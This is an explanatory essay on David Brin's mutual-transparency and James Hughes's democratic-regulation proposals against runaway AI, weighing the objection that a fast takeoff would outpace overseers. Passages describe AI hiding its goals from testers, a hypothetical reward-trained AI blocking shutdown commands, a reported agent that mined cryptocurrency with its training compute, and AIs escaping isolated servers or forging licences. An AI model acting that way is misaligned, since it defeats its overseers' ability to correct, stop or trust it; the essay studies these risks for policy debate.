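# Transparency and democratic oversight as safeguards against runaway AI, and the objection that they are too slow

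## The two safeguards and the objection to them

Transparency and democratic oversight are two proposed safeguards against an artificial intelligence that improves itself quickly and slips out of human control. David Brin, an American science-fiction writer and futurist, thinks rivals could stop such an AI, as long as powerful parties can see and restrain one another. James Hughes, an American bioethicist and sociologist, looks to elected governments and their agencies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since about 2000, expected little from regulators and wanted to build safety into the AI's own goals.

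The main objection to outside checks, called the outpacing objection, is that a fast-improving AI would get beyond its human overseers before they could notice the danger, decide what to do and act. Critics usually add that the overseers might come to serve the party they oversee, and that the AI might deceive them.

### Who argued, and where

The dispute developed among transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans well past their present limits. It ran from about 2000 to 2013, much of it on mailing lists. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied to a critic on four of these lists at once: SL4, where people discussed superhuman intelligence, and the lists of the World Transhumanist Association, the Extropy movement and AI developers.

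In April 2000, an essay from outside these circles prompted a case for regulation. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, urged the world in *Wired* magazine to "relinquish" research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) agreed with Joy about the danger but thought relinquishment was hopeless, because nations would not give up technologies that also cure diseases and make energy. He proposed global regulation instead. Hughes ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and advocates democratic transhumanism, the view that society should develop technologies that transform human life, under democratic control and with fair access.

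Brin came to the subject from surveillance and privacy, the theme of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* he later applied the same idea to AI. He calls it reciprocal accountability, an arrangement in which parties of comparable power can see, criticise and restrain one another. He was still making the argument in January 2026, against "glowering doomers" who expect vast machine minds to crush humanity (Brin, 2026).

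Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His most persistent opponent on regulation was Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who argued for government control of AI on the SL4 list in 2003. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that a conference on superhuman intelligence had no speaker in favour of regulation, and he named Hughes as the obvious choice.

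Hughes spoke at the next summit, in San Francisco in September 2007. The Singularity Institute convened it and about 600 people attended, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he told the audience that he shared their beliefs that human-level AI was likely and probably very dangerous. They disagreed about the remedy, and to a large extent about how much time there would be to apply one.

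People close to the institute also disagreed about how much time there would be. The economist Robin Hanson expected advanced AI to speed up economic growth enormously, perhaps until the economy doubled in months, but he doubted that this would be a catastrophe. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as a book in 2013.

### AGI, Friendly AI and takeoff

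Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This definition comes from *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the debate by Kaj Sotala, who then worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015). They contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which does one kind of thing well, but admit that they draw the line sharply only for simplicity. This makes the distinction difficult for a regulator to use, because the regulator would have to write the line into a rule.

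Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for AI whose own goals are designed to benefit people, so that safety does not depend on outside checks. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out the design features he thought such an AI would need. The Singularity Institute later emphasized that the AI's benevolent motives had to stay "reliably stable under self-improvement", meaning that they would persist as it rewrote itself. If the design worked, it would matter much less how fast the AI improved or how slowly governments moved.

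Speed is an issue because of recursive self-improvement. An AI good enough at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version would be better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

A simple case, adapted from one that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, uses only faster hardware. Suppose an AI that works at the pace of human engineers needs two years to design and build a computer on which it runs twice as fast. On the new machine the same amount of work takes one year, then six months, then three. The AI runs at double speed after two years, at four times human speed after three, at eight times after three and a half, and at sixteen times after three years and nine months. Add up all the design periods, however many there are, and the total never reaches four years:

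2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … < 4

In reality, physical limits would eventually end the process. The AI would also move more slowly while it needed people to run the factories, and the four-year total would change if each doubling took more work than the last. But the example shows why some writers worry. Half of the four years passes before the first doubling, and most of the change comes in the last few months.

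An AI might also become more capable without faster hardware, by improving its own software. And if cheap computers are already plentiful when somebody first writes the software for AGI, thousands or millions of copies could start work almost at once.

A takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater power. A soft takeoff is slow enough for people to keep intervening, while a hard takeoff is too quick for them to correct errors. Authors differ on how quick a hard takeoff is. The AI developers Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, reported guesses from a few milliseconds to "weeks or months". Sotala and Yampolskiy included anything up to a few years, because even that might be too little time for society to react.

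If an AI went from human level to world dominance in two years, that would be a hard takeoff under the longer limit but not the shorter one. The longer limit is already based on how slowly institutions act, so under it, saying that regulation would fail in a hard takeoff is close to a tautology. With a limit of weeks, the same statement is a claim about how fast governments can move.

A takeoff can also change speed partway through. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe one that stays soft for ten years, long enough for people to relax, and then turns hard after a breakthrough in hardware. Ben Goertzel, one of the two developers who reported the shorter limit, expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, somewhere between soft and hard, and did not find this reassuring.

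### Four steps against a deadline

Oversight of a dangerous technology takes four steps. Somebody has to notice that something has changed, understand what it means, decide on a response, and act. The time all this takes is the oversight delay. Against it stands the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer stop or correct the system. If T is the time between the dangerous development and the point of no return, oversight works only when

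notice + understand + decide + act < T

Suppose the AI that builds its own computers reaches the point of no return when it runs at sixteen times human speed. Overseers who noticed the first doubling as it happened would have 21 months before the remaining three doublings were complete. If they noticed only at the second doubling, they would have nine months, and at the third, three. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law would be in time only in the first case.

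Speed causes harm by shrinking T. The survey reports that Goertzel and a co-author suggested governments may not take AGI seriously until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement too striking to ignore. By then full AGI might be close, and a new arms-control treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate than the time left. In this scenario, people notice and understand what is happening but run out of time while deciding how to respond.

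Secrecy undermines the first step because a company can build a powerful system and use it in-house without releasing it, and the public cannot respond to a system it does not know about. The months before outsiders find out still count against T, so a fairly slow takeoff in secret can leave them no better off than a fast one in the open. Brin thinks secret projects are the most likely to end badly.

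Capture, when an overseer comes to serve the party it oversees, mostly distorts the agency's decisions. The agency may have the facts and still do nothing, or choose a measure that doesn't hurt the company. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that lobbying shapes legislation and that many established interests would have money at stake in AGI. Hughes also anticipated this, and wanted citizens to keep pressure on regulatory agencies so that nobody could weaken or co-opt them.

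Deception undermines the second step by leading overseers to draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Either the developer or the AI itself might deceive them. Hughes conceded that laboratories could deceive any system for monitoring them, and he was writing about biology, where there are at least buildings to inspect. An AGI with the wrong goals could behave well while people tested and trained it, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think it might hide its goals far better than a human could.

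Not all four of these problems depend on a hard takeoff. Speed and secrecy delay the response, so more time would help. But a captured agency may never respond, and a successful deception may last as long as the deceiver needs, so either could defeat oversight even if AI improved over decades. Defending Brin or Hughes by showing only that takeoff will be slow therefore leaves part of the objection unanswered.

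The two safeguards also help at different steps in the chain. Open scrutiny among rivals should help most with noticing and understanding a problem, although Brin expects the rivals to do some of the restraining as well. Laws and agencies mainly provide a way to decide and to act with authority, and inspection gives them some part in the earlier steps.

### Whom the critics had in mind

Much of the objection was aimed at regulation in general, or at any scheme for keeping AIs in check with other AIs, rather than at Brin and Hughes in particular. Yudkowsky's best-known remark on regulation dates from 2001, three years before Hughes published *Citizen Cyborg*. In that remark, quoted in Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Yudkowsky expected that any set of rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He was criticizing the competence of legislators,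 and his criticism would apply at any speed of takeoff.

The argument from speed appears in the SL4 discussion of the same month, where Goertzel suggested that the real division lay between people who expected a hard takeoff and people who expected a soft one, and that government regulation and careful peer review were potentially relevant to the soft kind. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, accepted that if machines became superintelligent before the public and the government could act, there was no need to worry about regulation, "because it will be too late", but he expected years or decades of warning. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, extended the point to any plan that depends on winning over a majority, arguing that such movements take a great deal of time and effort and usually fail.

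Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Hughes as one of several writers who want state agencies and international cooperation to control AGI as they have controlled earlier technologies. In a passage on mass surveillance, they cite Brin for his views on privacy but do not mention his idea of rival AIs. The objections that follow, about slow treaties, hidden projects and lobbying, apply to regulation whoever proposes it, and Sotala and Yampolskiy are still "generally supportive of regulation". They are more critical of proposals to fit AGIs into society under shared laws, which they think could work only in a soft takeoff and only if people already had some AGIs they could trust to enforce the laws. Brin's scheme resembles these proposals, and he was not the first to think of it. A writer for the Foresight Institute, a group concerned with emerging technologies, traced the idea of many machine minds holding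 one another to account back to *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

In a 2007 talk, Hughes said he had heard this objection from believers in a coming superintelligence, who roll their eyes at him and explain that AIs will "bootstrap themselves into godhood in 3.5 seconds". He chose the figure to mock them, so it is poor evidence of what any particular critic believed. He replied, "Well, okay, maybe," and said that if they were right, people would have to talk about how to prevent it. His chapter of the same year gives a more practical answer, that governments must set up the agencies before the threats emerge.

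## How Brin's mutual scrutiny is meant to work

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), Brin describes two cities of the near future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post, and street crime has almost vanished. In one city, only the police receive the pictures. In the other, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch, including the ones inside police headquarters, and an officer who arrests a teenage shoplifter follows the rules carefully because strangers may be watching. Brin thought the cameras would come whatever the law said, but that people could still decide who got to look through them.

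The book's argument about surveillance starts from the claim that people are bad at seeing their own mistakes. The only remedy Brin knows of is criticism from other people. Leaders hate criticism and have usually been able to silence it, so they have kept making blunders that the people below them could see. He credits the success of modern Western societies to their habit of making even the powerful answer for what they do.

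He is blunter in *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, an essay for Hughes's institute, the IEET, where he writes that everyone is deluded, including leaders. Logic and scientific training might cut a person's error rate by half, or even a hundredfold, but people can't catch all their own mistakes. A rival has no attachment to your mistake and may gain by exposing it. If you lose money, votes or reputation as a result, you have a reason to fix the mistake and to look for the next one before a rival does.

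Openness can also deter bad behavior before anyone complains. Diners in a restaurant could stare at the next table, but they seldom do, because others would catch them. If paper screens separated the tables, a snooper could poke a hole and peep without risk of being caught.

Mutual scrutiny also needs many critics who think differently. In *Disputation Arenas* (2000), Brin compares them to T-cells, the immune cells that roam the body, each alert for a different threat. If one critic misses a problem, another might catch it. Suppose ten critics work independently and each has a 20 percent chance of spotting a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the ten think so much alike that they either all see it or all miss it, the chance is only 20 percent.

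### The five arenas

Brin argues that modern societies have built this kind of criticism into a few institutions, which he calls accountability arenas. In 2000 he listed four (markets, democracy, science and the courts) and hoped the internet would become the fifth. He later named sports as the fifth instead. People enter these arenas for selfish reasons, and the rules are meant to make cheating hard enough that the better product, policy or theory often wins.

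In each of the original four, rivals first prepare privately, in safety among their allies, and then meet in public.

| Arena | Where rivals prepare | Where they meet | What improves over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markets | Companies | Shops | Goods and services |
| Democracy | Political parties | Elections | Policies |
| Science | Laboratories | Conferences | Theories |
| Courts | Confidential talks with lawyers | Trials | The law itself |

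Brin does not want to abolish secrecy. He thinks the internet of 2000 failed as an arena because it gave people plenty of places to gather with their own side and hardly any where they had to face their opponents.

Public scrutiny may come too late for AI. A bad toaster does little harm until it reaches the shops, where customers and competitors can find out what is wrong with it. A dangerous AI might do its damage, or escape, while it is still in the laboratory, before customers and competitors could examine it.

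The arenas work only if, among other conditions, the competitors are roughly equal. A monopolist can ignore its competitors, and a ruling party that controls the courts and newspapers can ignore the opposition. For AI, Brin asks for systems that are independent of one another, relatively equal, and motivated to hold each other to account. He admits this would be difficult to set up.

Rivals also need rules and someone to enforce them. According to a summary by the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, Brin holds that competition has only ever brought benefits when it was regulated. His clearest example is sport, which would soon break down without strict rules against cheating. He also thinks written rules are not enough. He points out that nearly every new Latin American state of the early nineteenth century copied US checks and balances, and says that none stayed consistently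 free. He thinks the difference was a popular culture that taught North Americans to distrust authority.

Mutual scrutiny also requires repeated rounds. Scientists may reject a good theory for years before they accept it, and voters may try several bad policies before they find one that works. Brin concedes that this is slow and wasteful, but replies that a living system needs robustness more than efficiency.

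Repeated rounds are possible only if people survive their mistakes. Brin does not list this as a condition, but his examples depend on it. A company can go bankrupt without bringing down the market, and a party that loses an election can stand again. He also appeals to nature, where competition has eventually restored the balance after some species bred out of control. But an ecosystem can regain its balance and still lose some of its species, and in the case of AI people would be one of the species.

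### Codes, bans and regulators

Brin prefers rivalry partly because he has little faith in the alternatives. He argues that priests and sages preached good behaviour for thousands of years but barely affected the worst offenders. He still values ethics as a standard by which decent people can judge themselves, but he does not expect it to restrain human or artificial predators.

Brin also doubts that built-in rules would restrain AI. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Brin wrote a novel that completed one of Asimov's series, and he told the podcast host Paul Thies in April 2023 that it taught him that very intelligent beings under strict laws become lawyers and interpret the laws however they like. He adds on the page for his 2026 book *AIlien Minds* that an AI taught ethical values will also find countless counterexamples in its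 training data.

The lawyer argument is good against rules that an AI would rather not follow. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, which would want what is good for people and so would have no reason to look for loopholes, though it is not clear that anyone can build such a system.

Brin rejects renunciation and tight regulation mainly on political grounds. A despot could halt a technology, but he doubts that a free society would do so without first suffering some "awful trauma". He says the same about close controls on a technology's raw materials. His argument is a prediction that governments will not act in time, and it does not show that the controls would fail if governments imposed them.

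Brin argues against a moratorium on AI. In 1975 biologists paused some genetic engineering research and met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety procedures. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from *AIlien Minds* printed in Metro Silicon Valley, Brin calls this a moratorium that worked. There were few laboratories, they knew one another, and nearly all of them agreed to stop, as did their governments. He told Thies that practical solutions were already available too. He sees none of these conditions in AI, where some developers expect trillions in profit and others may work in secret. He thinks a forced pause would drive talented people into the secret laboratories, much as anti-communist persecution in the 1950s drove the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen from the United States to China.

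One scientist's career is weak evidence of how a whole industry would behave, but the point is a fair objection to any pause that leaves out major developers.

Brin's dislike of tight regulation is in some tension with his insistence that competition needs rules. He probably objects to an authority that decides which technologies may exist, but accepts one that stops rivals from cheating. Even so, courts and government agencies would in practice have to break up monopolies, protect whistleblowers and punish fraud, so Brin's safeguard depends on democratic government more than his attacks on regulation suggest.

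### An unsafe design in the open and in secret

Brin thinks secrecy makes most technological disasters possible. In an interview with Gizmodo around 2014, he complained that the novelist Michael Crichton blamed scientific arrogance for catastrophes that, in Crichton's own plots, happened because somebody rushed a project in secret. Brin said that if AI projects were conducted openly, critics would look for failures and might find them in time for developers to correct them.

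Brin's usual example of a dangerous secret project is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Trading firms hide these programs from competitors, and therefore from scientific criticism. Brin told Thies that the firms in effect give the programs five laws, which make them feral, insatiable, amoral, relentless and secretive. He called this the most potentially lethal problem in AI, and in the 2026 excerpt he still called Wall Street the most dangerous place for secret research.

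The example shows that rivalry alone isn't enough, even on Brin's theory. Trading firms compete fiercely, but they can't inspect one another's programs, so nobody gains a reputation by exposing an unsafe one. The example is a weaker guide to where the greatest danger lies. Brin says, without giving figures, that the firms outspend leading universities on AI, but a program that only trades shares could be predatory and still lack the broad abilities it would need to take over anything else. In his May 2026 update to *AIlien Minds*, Brin chose Mythos, a system from the AI company Anthropic that finds security flaws in other software, as the biggest AI news since the book appeared.

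To see what openness is supposed to do, imagine a laboratory that trains an AI to run a company's servers and rewards it for every minute they stay on. The designers forget that a shutdown ordered by the operators also reduces the reward, so the AI can earn more by blocking the shutdown command than by obeying it.

An open laboratory publishes the reward rule and its test records. An engineer at a competing company reads the rule, suspects the problem and trains a small copy of the system, which blocks the shutdown command in 30 of 100 tests. Her company publishes the result because exposing a rival's flaw helps its own sales. Customers refuse to sign until the laboratory fixes the flaw. The laboratory changes the rule so that the AI loses no reward from an ordered shutdown, then publishes new tests, and the competitor starts looking for other flaws. The laboratory has lost a few weeks and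 some contracts, and other laboratories now know to check for the same mistake.

In a closed laboratory, the first tests look excellent because the servers never go down. Everybody who sees the results wants the product to succeed. A junior engineer who notices the problem has to convince managers who have already promised a launch date, and if they overrule her, no outsider will know about her warning. The company installs the system, and the flaw comes to light when an operator urgently needs to turn it off.

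This example favors Brin's argument because the mistake is in a written rule that a competitor can read in an afternoon. If the flaw were something the AI had learned by itself, publishing the rule would help much less, and outsiders would need to run the system and watch what it did. The competitor might also prefer to copy the design because it kept servers running so well. Publishing the rule would also give instructions to anyone who wanted to build an AI that resisted shutdown.

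In the May update, Brin describes a similar real case. An AI agent affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency without being told to, using computing power meant for its training. Researchers caught it, and because the case became public, other developers could look for the same behaviour in their own systems.

### Watching the powerful

People often confuse Brin's idea with sousveillance (from the French for "below" and "to watch"), in which ordinary people record those in authority. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) describes how Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and his students took wearable cameras into shops and malls, partly to see how hard the staff would try to stop them. They aimed to make the watcher and the watched more equal, and to confront organisations with their own methods. The paper's best-known example is the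 bystander who filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991.

Brin likes sousveillance and uses the word himself, but he wants citizens and officials to watch each other, and powerful institutions to do the same. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, adapts a scheme of Brin's that sorts societies by who has surveillance technology. The result is oppression if only the government has it, and unstable government if only citizens do. In Brin's transparent society, both have it. Kling reports that Brin thinks taking the technology away from the state is neither feasible nor desirable.

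A citizen with a camera cannot film what an AI does inside a computer, but a rival developer or an employee might understand it. Brin told Gizmodo that if the public protects whistleblowers, conspiracies will have to stay small, because the plotters can trust only a few people. Such protection would make it hard to hide a project with thousands of staff, but would help less against a dangerous AI that a handful of people could build.

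In 2008 the security expert Bruce Schneier attacked the idea that mutual visibility protects the weak. When a police officer demands your identification, Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, points out, the officer can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. You can ask to see the officer's identification in return, but there is little you can do with it. Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them:

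value of information = (amount of information)^(power)

Suppose each side learns 10 units about the other. A citizen with a power of 1 gains 10¹, or 10, while an agency with a power of 3 gains 10³, or 1,000. Although both have disclosed the same amount, the gap between them has grown. Schneier therefore supports forced openness for governments and opposes it for ordinary people.

Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that if powerful people get more out of information, they also get more out of hiding it, so a secretive society would serve them even better. He also thought one-way openness was unworkable, because somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and the powerful will influence that decision. His remedy is to set elites against each other, such as regulators against tycoons and unions against managers, and to let citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations.

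This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. Brin now relies on the citizen finding an ally about as strong as the police department, rather than on visibility to make the citizen its equal. He says judges throw out the charges "every time" police arrest someone for recording them. He gives no count, but even if he is right, the citizen depends on the judge to win.

Schneier's own example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old who was arrested over a shooting in New York and secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective then denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury. The recording mattered only because a court could punish a detective for lying.

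### Against a much stronger AI

Brin's conditions hold fairly well among the organisations that build AI, as long as none gets far ahead. They can understand each other's work, they compete for customers, and courts can fine them. Mutual scrutiny could therefore catch many dangerous designs before anyone builds them. Brin presumably had this in mind when he wrote that he "wholly approved" of OpenAI, whose founders said it would keep AI research transparent and accountable.

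Equality is the first condition to fail once an AI is much stronger than the people watching it. Schneier's problem then becomes much worse, because the AI could learn more from watching people than they could from watching it. Brin's answer to Schneier was a powerful ally, such as a judge, but there may be no human institution strong enough to play that role against such an AI. Brin told Thies that no human is fast enough to see through an AI's bad schemes, so he looks to other AIs for help.

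It is also unclear what an AI would lose by being exposed. Exposure hurts a dishonest company because the company has a name, customers and money. A program that can copy itself and drop its old identity would lose much less. Brin has worried about this since at least 2023, when he told Thies that the top research priority should be putting "cell walls" around AIs, so that each is a distinct individual with interests of its own. By March 2026, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he wanted to require a unique digital licence for every AI agent, meaning every system that acts on its own. Mandatory licensing needs an authority to issue licences and deal with unlicensed agents, which again closely resembles regulation.

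A fast takeoff would leave little time for repeated rounds of criticism and correction. In the earlier example, an AI builds its own faster computers, and the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If critics need six months to expose a flaw and get it fixed, they have time for four rounds before the first doubling, two more before the second, one before the third and none before the fourth. A mistake that takes the system past the point of no return is also not survivable in the sense that Brin's arenas require.

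Brin's earlier writing suggests he expected more time. In his essay on how AI might come about, he suggested that each brain cell might do hundreds of hidden computations for every signal it sends, which would put human-level hardware much further off. He also liked the idea that an AI might have to grow up slowly in a robot body, in a human family, which would give its teachers years of chances to correct it. The language models of the 2020s instead learned mostly from text.

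Brin has noticed the change of pace. He published *AIlien Minds* in March 2026 as an e-book and print-on-demand paperback because he thought it would be hopelessly out of date by the time his regular publishers were ready, and he posts updates almost every month. But his remedy is much the same as in 1998. The new book's last chapter is about disputation, and in January 2026 he still called reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. On his blog, he complains that people in the industry keep picturing AI as the property of corporate lords, as copies spreading everywhere, or as a single Skynet, the machine tyrant of the *Terminator* films. He says none of these gives anyone a reason to behave accountably.

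Brin now writes less about who can see whom and more about what AIs gain from their behaviour. His May update discusses a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a single server with no outside connection. He thinks this isolation is a mistake, because evolution will favour the systems that escape, and those will be the ancestors of all that follow. For this to happen, AIs would have to vary, copy themselves and survive outside. A system that never gets out of its server leaves no descendants, though one escape might be enough for the process to begin.

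The same reasoning counts against his licences, since evolution would also favour agents that forged them or operated without them. Brin answers that being a registered individual has to benefit an agent more than escaping does. As of May, he had promised to explain how to achieve this but had not yet done so.

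## How Hughes's democratic regulation is meant to work

Hughes's programme began as an answer to Bill Joy. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because their products may be able to copy themselves, so one engineered germ or robot could become millions. Nuclear weapons also require scarce uranium or plutonium, whereas Joy feared that a small group could use the newer technologies for mass destruction with knowledge alone. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and that robots able to make evolved copies of themselves would be only a small step further.

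Joy rejected the defences he considered. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a planetary immune system of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking living things, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought shields against robots and engineered germs would have the same problem, and he did not expect them to be ready in time. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies and even the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

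Relinquishment would need extensive policing. Joy wanted inspectors to verify it online and at physical sites, under a system like the one for biological weapons but far larger. Companies would have to reveal some of their secrets, so he called for new ways to protect intellectual property. Scientists would follow a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if doing so seriously harmed them personally. Regulation would require most of the same measures. If inspectors found a laboratory working on self-replicating robots, Joy would presumably have them close it, while Hughes would have them check whether it was safe.

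### Why Hughes rejects a ban

Hughes thinks governments should act even if a catastrophe is unlikely. In his 2007 chapter, Hughes recalls that before the first atomic test, in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist, suggested that it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to run a risk of three in a million or more. Those odds sound negligible, but with eight billion people alive they are equivalent to an average of 24,000 deaths:

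8,000,000,000 × 0.000003 = 24,000

A government can therefore have good reason to spend money on preventing an AI disaster that it does not expect to happen.

Hughes doubts that nations would give up useful technologies, and argues that a ban would also stop work on defences. Researchers have to handle smallpox or anthrax to develop vaccines against them, so a country that obeyed the ban would be helpless against one that cheated. Humanity also faces natural dangers, such as new diseases and asteroids, and Hughes suspects that renouncing technology might be riskier over several decades than developing it.

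The argument about defences applies fairly well to AI, since people may need capable AI to catch dangerous AI. The argument about natural dangers is weaker, because scientists can make vaccines and track asteroids without building a machine that redesigns itself. Joy also asked for less than Hughes suggests. Hughes argues mostly against bans on whole fields, but Joy wanted to limit only the technologies that are too dangerous. A ban on self-improving AI, for example, would leave most medical software legal.

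Joy's fears began in a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the new technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Hughes doubts that guidelines are enough. Voluntary codes can gain time, especially if the leading countries also restrict exports, but the technology will eventually spread to people who never agreed to the code.

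### From national agencies to global inspection

Hughes starts from the way democracies have dealt with toxic chemicals and dangerous cars. People investigate the harm and inform the public, who press for new laws and agencies to enforce them. He wants governments to treat emerging technologies the same way, with advice from fairly independent experts. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the US Congress this kind of advice until it closed in 1995. Regulators would also set laboratory standards for tracking materials, keeping records, and training and vetting staff.

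Hughes borrows one detailed proposal from the Harvard biologist George Church. Machines that print DNA could make a dangerous virus, so Church wanted manufacturers to fit each machine with an electronic locator and program it to refuse dangerous sequences. Manufacturers would also sell the machines only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the specialised chips on which companies train large models, though Hughes did not suggest this in 2007.

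National rules do little good if the dangerous work can move to another country. Hughes found that most international rules of the time were voluntary or had no means of enforcement. No international rules except intellectual property law covered computers that might develop a will of their own. He therefore wants treaties that create agencies with the power to monitor and inspect laboratories everywhere. States that refused to comply would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

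Inspection gets harder as laboratories shrink. A nuclear weapons plant is difficult to hide, but a few people could do dangerous biology in a small building. Hughes thought AI research needed no identifiable facility, so somebody would have to watch the world's computer networks instead. Public and private groups already cooperated to fight computer viruses. He proposed that they work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for emerging "self-willed information architectures", meaning machine minds with purposes of their own. He thought such a mind might appear spontaneously, because the internet was already about as complex as a human brain.

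Hughes does not explain how a monitor would recognise a dangerous AI. Antivirus programs of that period mostly compared files with samples of known viruses, but there would be no earlier sample for recognising the first dangerous AI. Another of his examples, the World Health Organization's outbreak network, is a better model because doctors can report an unusual illness before anyone has identified the germ. The equivalent for AI might be a sudden, unexplained use of computing power. The warning would help only if people could still stop the system when they received it.

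AI research has since become easier to locate because companies now train the strongest models in enormous data centres. These are conspicuous enough to have become a political issue. In its May Day newsletter, IEET (2026) recommended an essay on why the left should try to democratise AI instead of fighting data centre construction. Inspectors would know where to find these data centres, but a thief could copy a finished model's files and run them on far fewer machines, so network monitoring would still matter after training.

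Hughes would also let national and international authorities review some research before publication and remove dangerous details. Joy and Kurzweil came close to agreeing on this in 2005, when they jointly condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Brin's approach favors openness instead, since a censor who hides dangerous details may also hide mistakes from critics. The greater danger with a virus genome is probably that somebody will use it, whereas with an AI company's safety tests it is usually that nobody outside the company will notice what it missed.

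The programme also needs public money, because companies earn little by preventing a disaster that may never happen. In 2004 the United States started Bioshield, a multibillion-dollar effort to encourage drug companies to develop vaccines and treatments against biological weapons. The companies stayed away because their main customers would be governments stocking up for an emergency. Hughes wants public funds for defensive research and a special tax on firms that profit from the risky technologies. He notes that AI may be a partial exception, since people pay for antivirus software.

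Some of the money would go into safer designs. Like Brin, Hughes expects little from Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thinks would work about as well as moral education does on people. He has more hope for failsafes that engineers could use if a machine began to act on its own.

### Open societies and the first disaster

Unions and civic groups would help watch for threats. Employees often know which laboratory is careless, and residents may notice a strange pattern of illness. In a democracy they can organise, publicise the problem and press the regulator to act, which people under an authoritarian government can't safely do. Hughes concludes that regulators in free and transparent societies are more likely to spot new threats. He expects the main dangers to come from secret military programmes and groups that hide in closed countries.

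This argument is stronger for pollution than for AI. People who live near a chemical plant may smell a leak or fall ill, but they cannot tell whether a nearby company has trained a dangerous model. Its staff would have to raise the alarm. Companies in open societies can also legally keep many secrets, and some democratic governments have helped them do so in the history of arms control.

Laws on cars and toasters could be written after accidents happened, but Hughes wants the new agencies in place before the first disaster because it might leave no survivors to learn from it.

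Early preparation also shortens the oversight delay. Suppose a legislature needs a year to pass a law and the new agency needs another year to hire inspectors. The inspectors then take two months to investigate a laboratory and one month to obtain an order against it. A government that starts from nothing needs 27 months, but one that already has the law and a staffed agency needs only three. In the earlier example of an AI that builds its own faster computers, 21 months pass between the first doubling of its speed and the point of no return. If both governments notice the first doubling as soon as it happens, the prepared one has 18 months to spare and the unprepared one is six months late.

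The difficulty is finding the political will before a disaster, since disasters often create it. Hughes replies that politics can change faster than experts expect, as it did when the Soviet Union collapsed. He also mentions the Islamist violence that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, but governments stepped up their defences against terrorism after those attacks, and he wants regulation to come before a disaster. Joy reckons that scientists also acted about 15 years too late when, in 1957, they began the Pugwash conferences on controlling nuclear weapons.

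### The nuclear and biological precedents

Joy and Hughes both cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a precedent, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Joy calls the American decision to stop developing biological weapons a "shining example of relinquishment". The United States had realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create, but that terrorists and hostile states could then easily copy them. Hughes replies that after the Americans signed the convention, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their programmes.

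Both accounts are right. The United States could make itself safer by not inventing weapons that others would copy, but the convention included no way for it to check that anyone else had stopped. The case is therefore better evidence for restraint by one country than for a worldwide ban.

In the 1990s governments began to discuss spot inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Hughes writes that the Bush administration withdrew from the convention in 2001, but it remained a member and rejected only the draft agreement on inspections. The motives he describes are still relevant to AI. The administration wanted to protect biotechnology companies' commercial secrets and keep its own biological defence research secret. Developing countries made the talks harder by insisting on help with peaceful biotechnology. Hughes claims that open societies with a free press and independent unions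 are the basis of effective global control, but the United States is such a society, and its blocking of the inspections counts against his claim.

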